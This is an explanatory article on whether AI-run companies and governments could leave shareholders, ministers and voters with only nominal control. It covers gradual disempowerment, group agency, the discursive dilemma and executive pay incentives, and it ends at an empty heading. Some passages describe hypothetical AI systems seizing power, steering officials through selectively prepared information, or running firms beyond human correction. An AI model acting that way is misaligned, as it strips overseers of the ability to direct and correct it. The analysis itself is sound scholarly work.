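# Would AI-driven corporations and governments take over from the humans who direct them?

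## The question and the terms it turns on

Companies and democratic states have people formally in charge of them. A company's shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints a chief executive. A country's voters elect a legislature, ministers govern with its support or under an elected president, and officials carry out the ministers' decisions. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to take over some of the work in both, including some decisions, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about how this will affect leaders, voters and shareholders. These people may continue to determine what their organisations do, or they may be left with *nominal direction*, in which a person holds the formal right to make a decision but does not determine it.

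People can delegate decisions without their direction becoming merely nominal. A shareholder who never opens an annual report, or a minister who leaves road repairs to an engineer, can still take back the decisions they handed over. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people routinely delegate while keeping the means to change goals, rules and authority, and the danger begins when they lose those means for good. Who or what does the daily work therefore matters less than whether anyone can still change the organisation's course.

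### Who formally directs a company and a state

Economists analyse such arrangements in terms of principals and agents. An *agent* acts on behalf of a *principal*, as an estate agent does when selling a house for its owner. On the usual account, shareholders are a company's principals and the managers are their agents. Milton Friedman popularised this view in a 1970 newspaper essay, and Michael Jensen and William Meckling formalised it in 1976.

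Ciepley (2019), in *Wayward Leviathans*, thinks they got the law wrong. In the American law he describes, a company's assets belong to the corporation, a legal entity distinct from everyone who works for it or invests in it. Shareholders own a financial instrument that the corporation sells to raise money. They elect the board, but they cannot override its decisions, sue it for ignoring their instructions or dismiss it before the next shareholder meeting. Managers are the agents of the corporation, which exists only in law and cannot give anyone an order. Medieval jurists compared it to a child who never comes of age, with the board as guardian. If Ciepley is right, the people usually called a company's owners direct it only by choosing its directors, and this was true long before AI.

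In a democracy, the chain of principals and agents runs from voters to legislators, then to ministers, then to officials. Voters do not issue instructions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats voting as a limit on what a government can do, since a government that pursues the wrong goals will lose office. Officials have to interpret a law before applying it, so they make part of the decision themselves. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. When a minister signs whatever her department drafts, she has formal authority, but the drafters have real authority.

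### The argument and the counterargument

Those who expect people to lose direction argue roughly as follows.

1. Every organisation has a *reward system*: the pay, promotion, votes or benefits that make some behaviour worth a person's while.
2. Managers, officials and voters respond to those rewards.
3. So the reward system shapes what the organisation does more than anyone's wishes do.
4. AI strengthens the reward system, and it reduces the organisation's need for people.
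5. So people will keep their titles and lose direction.

Few dispute that people respond to rewards. A chief executive whose pay depends on the share price will attend to the share price, and a legislator who wants another term will attend to whatever wins votes. But it does not follow that rewards count for more than wishes, because somebody may have set the rewards to get what she wished for. A board that pays its managers a bonus for fewer accidents, for example, is using a reward to direct the company. To conclude that rewards count for more, one must also show that nobody chose the reward system as a whole, or that the people who could change it benefit from leaving it alone.

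In *Emergences*, Hillis (2019), a computer scientist and inventor, argues that large companies have goals that no founder, shareholder, employee or customer chose or controls. For example, conspiracy groups flourished on Facebook because of its business model, although nobody at the company had decided that they should. He also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory, which he states as the requirement that a controller have as many possible states as the thing it controls. Taken strictly, that would mean nobody could drive a car. Controlling only the few outcomes one cares about requires far fewer states, so the Facebook example supports his view better.

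Hillis also suggests that machines tighten an organisation's control over its staff. An employee could once decline to apply a senseless or unkind company policy, but as more machines have the policy coded into them, she cannot solve the customer's problem even if she wants to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how competition could lead companies to replace human managers with AI, although nobody means to surrender authority. A firm that held back would fall behind its rivals, and once AI sets the pace, a firm needs more AI to keep up. Time's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* describes the same process continuing until even the chief executive's role is "largely nominal", and extends it from companies to nations.

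The counterargument is just as easy to set out.

1. Organisations run on people, who work, pay taxes and cooperate, and who can refuse to.
2. People also make the reward systems: boards set pay, legislatures pass laws, and voters choose legislatures.
3. What people have made they can change.
4. AI systems act with powers that people give them and can withdraw.
5. So people will go on directing companies and states for as long as they care to.

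*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, applies this to the *AI-run company*, a company in which an AI system makes the ordinary decisions, whoever owns it. Successful AI-run companies would accumulate resources. But people could still vote to forbid AI in critical sectors, or to license AI-run companies so that only those with a trustworthy record may grow large. Human owners also have no reason to let an AI system spend the company's money for its own purposes.

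Past experience gives the counterargument some support. Hillis himself says that people are not powerless to influence the goals of companies. In the discussion after his talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik observed that people had on average become healthier and safer as modern states and corporations spread. Her observation is good evidence that such organisations have served people, but weaker evidence that people were directing them, since people can benefit from an organisation they do not control.

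Both camps can agree that rewards influence people's behaviour. They disagree about whether the people inside a reward system can also change it, and whether they still could once the organisation no longer depended on them.

So far, businesses depend on people nearly as much as ever. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American business establishments use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. But the Census question covers use in any business function, so a firm can answer yes even if only one clerk uses a chatbot. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three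 years. When the Census Bureau asked American businesses about AI's effect on employment last winter, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest divided almost evenly between more jobs and fewer, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

These answers date from before the spring of 2026, and AI systems have improved a good deal since. Headcounts are also a poor guide to who makes the decisions. IMD's *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees* describes the delivery company DoorDash, which has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees. Software already does much of the work of managing those drivers: it hires them, evaluates them, sets their pay and fires them.

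### Three ways to lose direction

Suppose a minister wants her benefits agency to stop cutting off payments to people who miss an appointment. She might fail to direct it in at least three ways.

The agency might disobey. The minister gives the order, but the payments stop as before, perhaps because the agency's managers earn promotion by keeping costs down. This is the standard problem between principals and agents, and it is the easiest to notice because she knows what she ordered and can find out that it wasn't done. AI may well make it rarer. For the minister, software that applies a policy without exception is a better agent than a clerk who may act on his own opinions. In Hillis's example of the coded policy, the clerk therefore loses his discretion, while whoever writes the policy gains control.

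Or the agency might shape what she wants. Its software prepares her figures, selects the letters that reach her desk and drafts her options, and over the years she comes to believe that the rule works well. Everyone still obeys her, but she never gives the order. Citing the political theorist Steven Lukes, Bales (2024) notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that influencing people's preferences and beliefs is a way of exercising power over them, and that AI systems could steer a civilisation indirectly in this way. The case is hard to judge because outside influences shape everyone's wants. If the figures are accurate and would convince her wherever she saw them, she has learned something. There is reason to suspect that the agency is steering her if it would have shown her the same picture whatever the facts were.

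Finally, the agency might stop needing anyone who could object. It once depended on thousands of officials who could delay carrying out a cruel rule, and the state that paid them depended on taxes from people who could resist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) emphasises that states have relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. This dependence produces *implicit alignment*, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they cannot run without people's work, taxes and cooperation. The term *gradual disempowerment* means the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden seizure of power.

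In this last case, the agency might carry out the minister's order exactly. But she and the claimants have lost leverage, because no strike or tax revolt would force a change if the agency's software one day stopped following her orders. Audits and penalties can deal with disobedience, and independent sources of information can protect a minister from being misled by her own agency, but neither restores the bargaining power that people had from doing the work.

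### What disempowerment means

Bales, a philosopher, distinguishes two notions of power that people conflate in ordinary speech. One person has *power over* another to the extent that he can get her to do what she would not otherwise do. This need not disempower her. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions has power over the players, but they have consented to it and he uses it for their benefit. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over someone. On one philosophical view, which he mentions without adopting, a person who could exert such control dominates others even if he never exerts it. On this view, software that could overrule a company's board would dominate the board even if it never overruled a decision.

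*Power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, above all to build a good life by finding food and shelter, forming friendships, and doing something worthwhile. Bales calls the loss of this capacity incapacitation.

He then adds disenfranchisement, a condition of humanity as a whole in which human beings lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He suggests that one might analyse it as a loss of both kinds of power at the level of society. Humanity could be disenfranchised even while individuals live well and freely. For example, a pensioner whose savings are in prosperous AI-run companies might have ample power to live as he likes, with nobody ordering him about, but no say in what the companies do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the same condition on a larger scale, where people are numerous and well off but have no meaningful influence over where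 their civilisation is going.

When the subject is companies and states, disempowerment means this collective loss, and it comes in degrees. Bales mostly leaves aside whether it is always bad, though he distinguishes a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society from the loss of democratic control. He also concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. However, he is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, and an organisation could gradually slip out of the control of the people who direct it even if its software did not seek power.

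Two other outcomes are also often called takeovers. A small group of people might use AI to seize power over everyone else, in which case a few humans would still direct the state. Or an AI system might seize power to pursue its own goals, which is what Bales and others mean by an AI takeover.

### From Hobbes to Runciman

The idea that an organisation is a kind of machine is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing the state to an automaton such as a watch and calling it an artificial man, built by natural men for their protection. Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, stresses that Hobbes did not attribute any intelligence to this artificial man. Hobbes thought that groups were usually stupider than their members, and he saw it as the merit of his design that the state would work whether a clever person or a fool was in charge.

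Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, returned to the idea in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). A Dominican friar named Dubarle had reviewed his earlier work in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would predict how markets and opinion would move and work out the state's best decision. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but he feared the people who would use it to control everyone else. He also thought that when an organisation uses people as cogs, it hardly matters what the cogs are made of. He called bureaus, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood", and thought that letting them make our decisions was as risky as letting metal machines do so. Either kind may deliver exactly what someone asked for,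 like the monkey's paw in the horror story, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death.

Hillis gave the idea its current form in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), which describes governments and corporations as semi-autonomous constructions that people designed to serve them but that have developed goals of their own. He expected thinking machines to be like that, "only more so", and added that billions of people could not eat without these organisations. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* is more pessimistic about governments, because they write the law, and more optimistic about companies. It argues that boards only "ostensibly" run companies, since they habitually delegate, and that they will delegate more and more to computers. It expects little harm from this because companies mostly obey the law.

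Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, describes modern states and corporations as artificial agents that people began to build in the seventeenth century. He calls the resulting transformation in wealth, length of life and the scale of war the First Singularity. Unlike ancient Rome, he argues, these agents can be copied from place to place and work with whoever is there. He answers the objection that states and corporations consist of human beings by separating action from thought. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating without knowing what it does or why. Up to now, these agents have never entirely escaped their human make-up. Runciman fears that AI will let them do so, and that states, corporations and thinking machines will then have more in common with one another than with people. This goes well beyond Hobbes, whose artificial man could move but had no mind of its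 own and so could not decide to exclude people.

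## How an organisation can pursue goals its members do not share

Hillis thinks that large companies have goals nobody in them chose, and Runciman calls companies and states artificial agents. Yet a company acts only through people, and it is unclear how it could have a goal that none of them holds. Philosophers and economists have offered several explanations, the simplest of which involves just three people voting.

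### Three directors and a launch

Suppose a board of three directors has to decide whether to launch a product. They agree that the company should launch it if and only if it is safe and would be profitable. Anna thinks both are true. Ben thinks the product is safe but would lose money. Carla expects a profit but thinks the product is unsafe.

| | Is the product safe? | Would the launch be profitable? | Should the company launch? |
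|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

Each director reasons correctly, but the majority's answers contradict one another. Most directors think the product is safe, most think the launch will be profitable, and most think the company should not go ahead. The American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, and he and Christian List later built a theory of group agency on it.

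If the board votes on the launch itself, the launch fails, even though a majority considers the product safe and a majority considers it profitable. If it instead votes on safety and profit separately and applies the agreed rule, the company launches a product that two of its three directors oppose. Pettit argues in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deliberative democracy, in which members debate their reasons before deciding, leaves open which procedure to use. Still, directors who must give a regulator their reasons have some motive to vote on safety and profit separately, because they would struggle to justify dropping a product that the board had judged safe and profitable.

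A group's decision can depart even further from its members' views. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells Pettit's own example, in which three employees consider a pay sacrifice. A majority supports each criterion for making the sacrifice, but all three employees reject the sacrifice itself. The same could happen to the board if it added a third condition, such as that the launch is legal, and each director doubted a different condition. Each condition would pass two to one, and the company would launch a product that no director wanted to launch.

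The dilemma can arise from ordinary opinions. With two conditions, each director can hold one of four combinations of views, so three directors can hold 64 combinations between them. Six of these, or about 9%, produce the dilemma. The true frequency could be higher or lower, because real directors read the same papers and talk to each other.

A board that votes on premises is a simple *group agent*, an organisation that forms judgments and acts on goals in a way that cannot be inferred from any one member. Counting the directors who favour the launch does not predict what the board will do. In the table, only Anna favours the launch, and it goes ahead. If Ben came to think the product unsafe, Anna would still be the only one in favour, but the safety vote would fail and the board would drop the launch. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) cites mathematical results that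 generalise this. To keep its judgments consistent, a group may have to stop settling each question by its members' views on that question alone.

The directors could still stop the launch. Ben and Carla are a majority and could change the procedure, or Ben could vote that the product is unsafe even though he believes it is safe. The example also concerns a single decision, whereas Hillis was writing about goals that companies pursue for years.

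### A wish for money with a new owner

The goal people most often attribute to companies is making money. Goetz (2011), in *The UFAI among us*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, suggested that companies take this goal from their employees but change whom it benefits. ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI, an AI whose goals conflict with people's.) In his example, Joe, who works for Apple, wants more money for himself and thinks it more ethical to give money to Amnesty International than to Apple. If Joe were directing Apple towards his own goals, it would give its money to him and to charity. Instead, Apple behaves as if it had copied Joe's wish, "I want me to have more money", with "me" now meaning Apple. Goetz infers that Joe did not consciously direct the process, because Joe would have made sure the money still went to him.

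People who replied to the post found this less puzzling. One took "make money for Apple" to mean "make money for Apple's shareholders". On this view employees, like customers, can put pressure on a company but do not set its goals. Someone who bought Apple shares for her retirement also has a fair interest in managers not changing where the profits go. Another person said the goal comes from the people who build companies. They want money, so they build companies to make it, and if they had wanted cheese, they would have built companies to get cheese. Others thought executive pay showed that some employees do divert a company's money to themselves.

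These replies defeat the argument as Goetz states it. He shows at most that Joe did not choose Apple's goal, and somebody else may have chosen it. Joe may also work for a goal he does not share simply because Apple pays him to. But the reply about shareholders explains who benefits from Apple's profits better than it explains who decides to pursue them. If Ciepley is right, shareholders cannot give the board orders, and anyone who buys Apple shares today finds the goal already in place.

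One commenter suggested that if Apple made a lot of money and none of it went to the people with nominal influence over the company, that would be evidence that the company's goal had become independent of them. Apple pays dividends and buys back shares, so by this test it still serves its shareholders.

### Apple without Steve Jobs

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Kuipers argues that a large company is an agent in the sense used in AI textbooks, something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. He says the same of governments, unions and churches. A company's knowledge is in its files and in its employees' heads. Some of its reasoning happens when one person makes a decision and colleagues check it against the company's priorities before anyone acts. Kuipers accepts that a tiny company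 is effectively the same agent as its founder. But Apple removed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which Kuipers argues would have been impossible if the two had been the same agent.

Apple's removal of Steve Jobs shows that the company could act against his wishes, as a tennis club can when it expels its founder. It does not show that Apple was separate from the other people who ran it. Kuipers anticipates this objection and grants that the removal could be seen as politics among senior managers. He answers that the politics was how Apple made its decision, much as competing signals between neurons can settle what a brain does. Both descriptions may be correct, so the example cannot decide between them. A better example would be a company that acted against the wishes of its senior managers as well.

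Kuipers also thinks that a company's checks and balances usually stop even a founder or chief executive from changing its priorities much. Apple's later history only partly supports this. Jobs returned in 1997 and transformed what the company made, though it went on pursuing profit.

His example of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, is stronger. Its founders tried to protect the company's culture at the expense of shareholder value, and eBay, a shareholder, sued them. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled that the directors had chosen a for-profit company and so had to promote its value for stockholders. The people running Craigslist could not simply replace its goal with their own. But they were stopped by a shareholder and a judge, and the founders could have chosen another legal form at the start.

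### Survival without intention

A company can also look as if it seeks profit when nobody in it does. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still travelling are on that road, and an observer might praise their foresight. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can start again, and a new pattern of travel appears although nobody has changed route. Firms need profit as these travellers need petrol. Firms that lose money go out of business, so the ones we see are those that made a profit, whether through planning or luck.

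Alchian applies this to wages. Suppose wages rise and no businessman adjusts his workforce. Firms that already used less labour relative to their capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. AI could spread in the same way even if no manager ever replaced anyone with software, because firms founded with few staff might outlast the rest.

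Competitive pressure on firms is weaker than the comparison with evolution suggests. A firm needs to make some profit and do better than its actual competitors, but it doesn't need to make the largest possible profit. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. A firm with weak rivals can therefore spend money on whatever its managers care about.

Long survival is also poor evidence of purpose. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Some very old firms may likewise have survived by chance.

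Kuipers goes too far when he writes that Darwinian evolution ensures that surviving corporations focus on accumulating wealth. Selection explains why a population of firms looks profit-seeking, but it does not give any particular firm a goal, just as a plant can thrive on the sunny side of a house without wanting the sun. Selection for profit also explains little about governments and churches, which are funded by taxes and donations. Alchian accepted that people in business have purposes. They try things out, copy successful rivals, and sometimes do better than those rivals because the copy was imperfect.

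### Whether only people have goals

Richard Cyert and James March rejected the idea that a company has goals, writing in 1963 that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Gibbons (2019) explains in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* that they saw the firm as a political coalition whose members never fully agree. An executive holds the coalition together by bargaining, and much of what she offers is policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. The school then appears to have a goal, but that goal is what the dean promised in exchange for the majority's support.

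In 1976, Jensen and Meckling, whose account of shareholders as principals Ciepley disputes, described the firm as a legal fiction that joins contracts among individuals. Workers, lenders, suppliers and investors each pursue their own ends, and the contracts bring those ends into balance. Jensen and Meckling compared a firm's behaviour to a market's. Wheat prices result from many people's trades, and people don't usually think of the wheat market as having a goal.

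List argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Physicists believe in gravity on similar grounds. He points out that social scientists explain what firms and states do by treating them as agents. Economists model firms as maximising profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. "Microsoft intends to increase profits" may therefore describe the company itself, rather than being shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders intend.

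A company can pursue goals its members do not share even though we could also describe it person by person. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes that we can describe a human being as a mass of neurons but still need her beliefs and desires to explain how she votes.

List's argument depends on there being no adequate explanation that leaves out the group agent, and his opponents offer some. Cyert and March thought that insisting on consistent goals made it harder to explain how organisations decide. Alchian explains why firms look profit-seeking without attributing any aims to them. The discursive dilemma helps List more, because it shows why one cannot predict a group's decision by counting the members who want it. Even so, anyone who knew all the directors' opinions and the board's procedure could predict the launch without mentioning a group agent. List's case is probably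 strongest for organisations that act consistently for years under settled procedures, and weakest for those split into factions. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, compares List and Pettit's theory with the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals come to coordinate their intentions.

### Changing a goal that nobody chose

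If List is right, loyal employees may be carrying out a goal that none of them holds. Replacing them might not remove the goal, because it may come from the organisation's procedures. If Cyert and March are right, the company has no goal of its own, but there may still be nobody directing it. They thought a manager cannot treat the firm "as a simple instrument" and has to manoeuvre inside it as he would in the outside world. Bargaining can produce a policy that no member of the coalition would have picked. On either view, then, the people in charge may direct the organisation in name only.

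But people may still be able to change a goal that nobody chose. List points out that a group agent cannot act unless some of its members act. Managers and officials carry out its decisions; directors, owners or regulators authorise them; and founders or policy makers design its procedures. Ben and Carla could change their board's procedure at the next meeting, and a coalition's policy lasts only until somebody assembles a majority for a different one.

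Selection for profit is harder to resist from inside a firm than through legislation, because a company that gives up profit may fail and leave the market to its competitors. A legislature can change which practices make money, for instance by taxing a harmful one until it is no longer profitable. Kuipers agrees that people could in principle change the laws that govern companies, but he is less sure that they still have the power to do so, because companies influence political decisions about those laws.

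Most of these ways of changing course rely on people being part of the organisation. List notes that AI systems can run with little or no human input once in operation, which makes them potentially more autonomous than group agents. Kuipers imagined a company, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders. It would have nobody in Ben and Carla's position, so only outsiders such as legislators could change what it did.

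## CEO pay and whether the company steers its chief executive

If anyone inside a company can change its course, it should be the chief executive. She appoints the senior managers, controls the budget and brings plans to the board. But her pay depends on results, so the company may direct her too.

Suppose a chief executive wants to keep a research laboratory that she thinks will be valuable in ten years. Closing it would add $40 million to the company's market value this year. She would give up at most $150,000 of her own money to keep it. If her shares, options and bonus together bring her $5 for every $1,000 of added market value, closing the laboratory earns her $200,000, so she closes it.

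Nobody gave her an order, and she had the formal right to decide otherwise. But her pay plan would have been a better guide to her decision than her opinion of the laboratory. *The UFAI among us* describes an ordinary employee who works for a goal he doesn't share. On this argument, the chief executive is in the same position.

The outcome depends on the numbers. At $3 per $1,000, she would earn only $120,000 by closing the laboratory, so she would keep the laboratory open. And if she talked the board into the $5 plan herself, she has been directing the company all along, even if she now regrets the incentive it gives her.

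### The standard model of incentive pay

Economists usually explain such pay as a way round a problem of information. A board can see a company's results but cannot see how hard the manager worked for them. In the standard model, which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed in the 1980s, her pay is

w = a + bx

where *a* is a fixed salary, *x* is measured output and *b* is the share of output she receives. Output equals her effort *e* plus random noise with variance s². Effort costs her ce²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. She also dislikes risk, to a degree that *r* measures. Her pay varies with luck, and she dislikes this as much as she would dislike losing rb²s²/2 for certain.

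An extra unit of effort raises her expected pay by b and costs her ce, so she stops where the two are equal, at e = b/c. The board and the manager then have an amount to share between them, which is her effort minus what the effort and the risk cost her:

b/c − b²/2c − rb²s²/2

This is largest when b = 1/(1 + rcs²). The salary only determines how they divide it. With r = 2, c = 0.5 and s² = 1, the best b is one half.

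| Manager's share of output (b) | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A manager who kept the whole output would work twice as hard as one who kept half, but the extra effort and risk would offset everything she gained. If luck mattered more, with s² at 4, the best share would fall to 0.2.

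The manager's effort, b/c, does not depend on what she thinks the company should do. She dislikes work and risk and has no other wishes. Someone else chooses b with the owners' profit in mind. So in the model, a person, rather than the company itself, directs the manager through pay. In a real company, though, the directors may be responding to their own rewards.

In 1991 Holmström and Milgrom extended the model to jobs with several tasks. Suppose an hour spent on quarterly profit tires the chief executive exactly as much as an hour spent on safety, and the board can measure only profit. On a flat salary she would give some hours to safety out of conscience or interest, but a bonus for profit gives her a reason to move those hours to profit. If safety matters enough, the best bonus may be zero, even though the formula for a single task gave her half the output. A profit bonus can therefore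 lead the company to neglect safety even when both the board and the chief executive want it.

Boards can try to measure more. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that the share of large American companies in the S&P 500 index that tied executive pay to social and environmental goals rose from 12% in 2004 to 37% in 2013. The practice was more common in industries with high emissions, such as mining and oil extraction. Companies that adopted it later became more focused on the long term and more valuable. But companies choose whether to adopt such pay, so a change in the directors' priorities could have caused both the new pay plan and the new behaviour. A bonus for lower emissions also doesn't solve the original problem for anything the board still can't measure.

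### How much executives respond to pay

For much of the twentieth century, American chief executives' wealth depended rather little on their companies' results. Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, counting pay, options, the executive's own shares and the chance of dismissal. An executive who wasted $10 million of shareholders' money on a pet project therefore lost about $32,500, which is too little to make the chief executive in the example give up her laboratory.

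In the model, a share as low as 0.00325 would be best only if rcs² were about 307, compared with 1 in the worked example. Jensen and Murphy suspected that political pressure, inside and outside companies, kept boards from rewarding performance more. But the value of a large company can swing by billions of dollars for reasons no manager controls. An executive who bore 1% of a $5 billion fall would lose $50 million, so a sensible person may accept only a small share. Their figure is also out of date, since boards gave out far more stock and options in the 1990s and later estimates were higher.

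A larger stake does not prove that executives act differently because of it. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed others at length. Asked what their company might do if it was about to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter, 79.9% said it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% said it might delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Far fewer chose accounting measures such as drawing down reserves (27.9%) or postponing an accounting charge (21.3%). Separately, 78% said they would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother. Later papers often misreport this figure as the share who would do so to avoid missing a target.

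Graham and colleagues asked executives why meeting targets mattered, and bonuses ranked well below other reasons. Among executives of public companies, 82.2% agreed that meeting targets helped the share price and 77.4% that it helped the management's reputation, but only 40.1% agreed that it helped employees earn bonuses, and 30.3% disagreed. Interviewees said that a company's internal target for bonuses is often higher than outside analysts' forecast, so meeting the forecast does not earn anyone a bonus. They worried more about their careers. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one executive said. Among 46 private companies, 63% mentioned bonuses. The need to keep within the terms of their loans was mentioned by 69.6%, compared with 26.5% of public companies, and executives seem to have attended to whoever financed the company.

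Only about a tenth of those approached took part, and people may describe their own motives inaccurately, but executives had little reason to invent such an admission. Many thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because investors punished small misses so severely that missing a target could do more damage than postponing a project. An executive who disagreed with this way of running companies could not change it by ignoring it. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) claimed in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* that companies' legal efforts to hit earnings targets destroyed more value than the recent high-profile frauds had.

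Boards choose pay plans to suit their companies, which makes it hard to tell whether pay itself changes decisions. A firm with poor prospects, for example, might both cut investment and pay its chief executive differently. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) avoids this problem by using the timing of when executives' shares and options *vest*, meaning that executives can first sell or exercise them. The amount that vests in a particular quarter mostly depends on grants made years before, so it should have little to do with the company's prospects in that quarter. But it gives the chief executive a reason to want a high share price then, because she is likely to sell.

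The study used 26,724 quarterly observations of American companies from 2006 to 2010 to compare each company with itself at other times. In quarters when the value of vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold $140,000 more of their shares, and investment grew more slowly. The difference came to about $1.8 million a year at a median-sized company, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Companies were also more likely to issue good news about coming earnings in those quarters, and chief executives tended to sell shares in the days after the news.

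Edmans and colleagues consider two innocent explanations. The first is that boards might have timed shares to vest when good investments ran out. But the result held for grants at least two years old, and few boards can forecast a bad quarter that far ahead. The second is that the executives might have been cutting waste. One would then expect other signs of efficiency, but neither costs nor sales growth improved. This evidence is indirect, and Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, accepts that it is easier to show that pay causes a decision than that the decision harmed the company.

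The effect is also modest. On average, $785,000 of an executive's equity vested in a quarter, while another $5.7 million remained unvested and would lose value if the executive damaged the business. The link was generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders, who have reason to look past a single quarter's earnings. Pay in this study altered how much a company invested at the margin, which does not imply that pay determined what business the company was in or whether it bought a rival.

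If short-dated rewards make executives less patient, longer-dated rewards should make them more patient. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) tested this using shareholder votes on proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. The study covered 808 such proposals from 1997 to 2012, according to The Wall Street Journal (2016). Companies where 50.1% voted in favour should differ little from companies where 49.9% did, so comparing them is close to an experiment. On the day of the meeting, the share price rose 1.14% more where the proposal narrowly passed than where it narrowly failed. Profits at the companies where it passed dipped slightly over the following year and then rose. These companies also spent more on research and obtained more patents, including more that failed and more that were highly successful.

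The comparison covers only companies whose shareholders made such proposals. Flammer and Bansal think these companies resemble other large American firms with activist shareholders, but perhaps not the rest. Losing a vote is also a rebuke to managers, who may have responded to that as well as to the change in pay. Even so, the comparison is the best evidence here that people can use pay to direct a company, because executives looked further ahead after shareholders changed their pay to encourage it.

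### Tesla's award to Elon Musk

A few executives now have far more at stake than the ones Jensen and Murphy studied. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes an award that could give its chief executive, Elon Musk, up to 423,743,904 shares over ten years, or 12% of the company on an adjusted count. The shares are divided into twelve equal blocks. He earns the first if Tesla's market value reaches $2 trillion and the last if it reaches $8.5 trillion. Each block also requires meeting an operating goal. Four goals are for products: 20 million vehicles, one million robots, one million robotaxis in service and ten million subscriptions to driving software. The other eight are for profit. Meridian (2025), a consultancy that advises boards on pay, notes that the relevant measure of profit would have to rise from $13 billion to $400 billion for Musk to earn the full award.

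If Musk met every target, the shares would be worth about $1 trillion, according to InvestmentNews' *Tesla offers unprecedented $1 trillion pay package to Musk*. Tesla will deduct their value at the time of the grant, some $142 billion. After that deduction, he would gain more than $110 for every $1,000 added to the company's value, not counting the shares he already owned. That is over thirty times Jensen and Murphy's figure. In October 2026, Tesla valued this award at $132.3 billion at the time of grant, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026). The rest of the $158.36 billion was for an interim award that later became void. Musk has received nothing so far, and in 2025 he had no cash income and none of his equity unlocked.

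The targets may not show that the board directs Musk closely, even though he would forgo a great deal of money if he lost interest in robots. He had been promoting robots and self-driving taxis for years, and if the board copied his plans into the award, it is paying him to do what he already wanted to do. Other terms also favour him. He can vote each block of shares as soon as he earns it, although the shares do not become fully his until seven and a half or ten years after the grant, so meeting the board's targets gives him more votes in electing the board. After the third year, if events outside Tesla's control seriously hinder any product goal other than the one for vehicles, he can earn a block on market value alone. The profit measure excludes the cost of paying people in shares, so the expense of his own award does not count against him.

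More than three quarters of the votes cast at the November 2025 shareholder meeting were for the award. The shareholders who voted for it may have thought it would direct Musk, or only that it would keep him at the company.

### Have executives captured the company?

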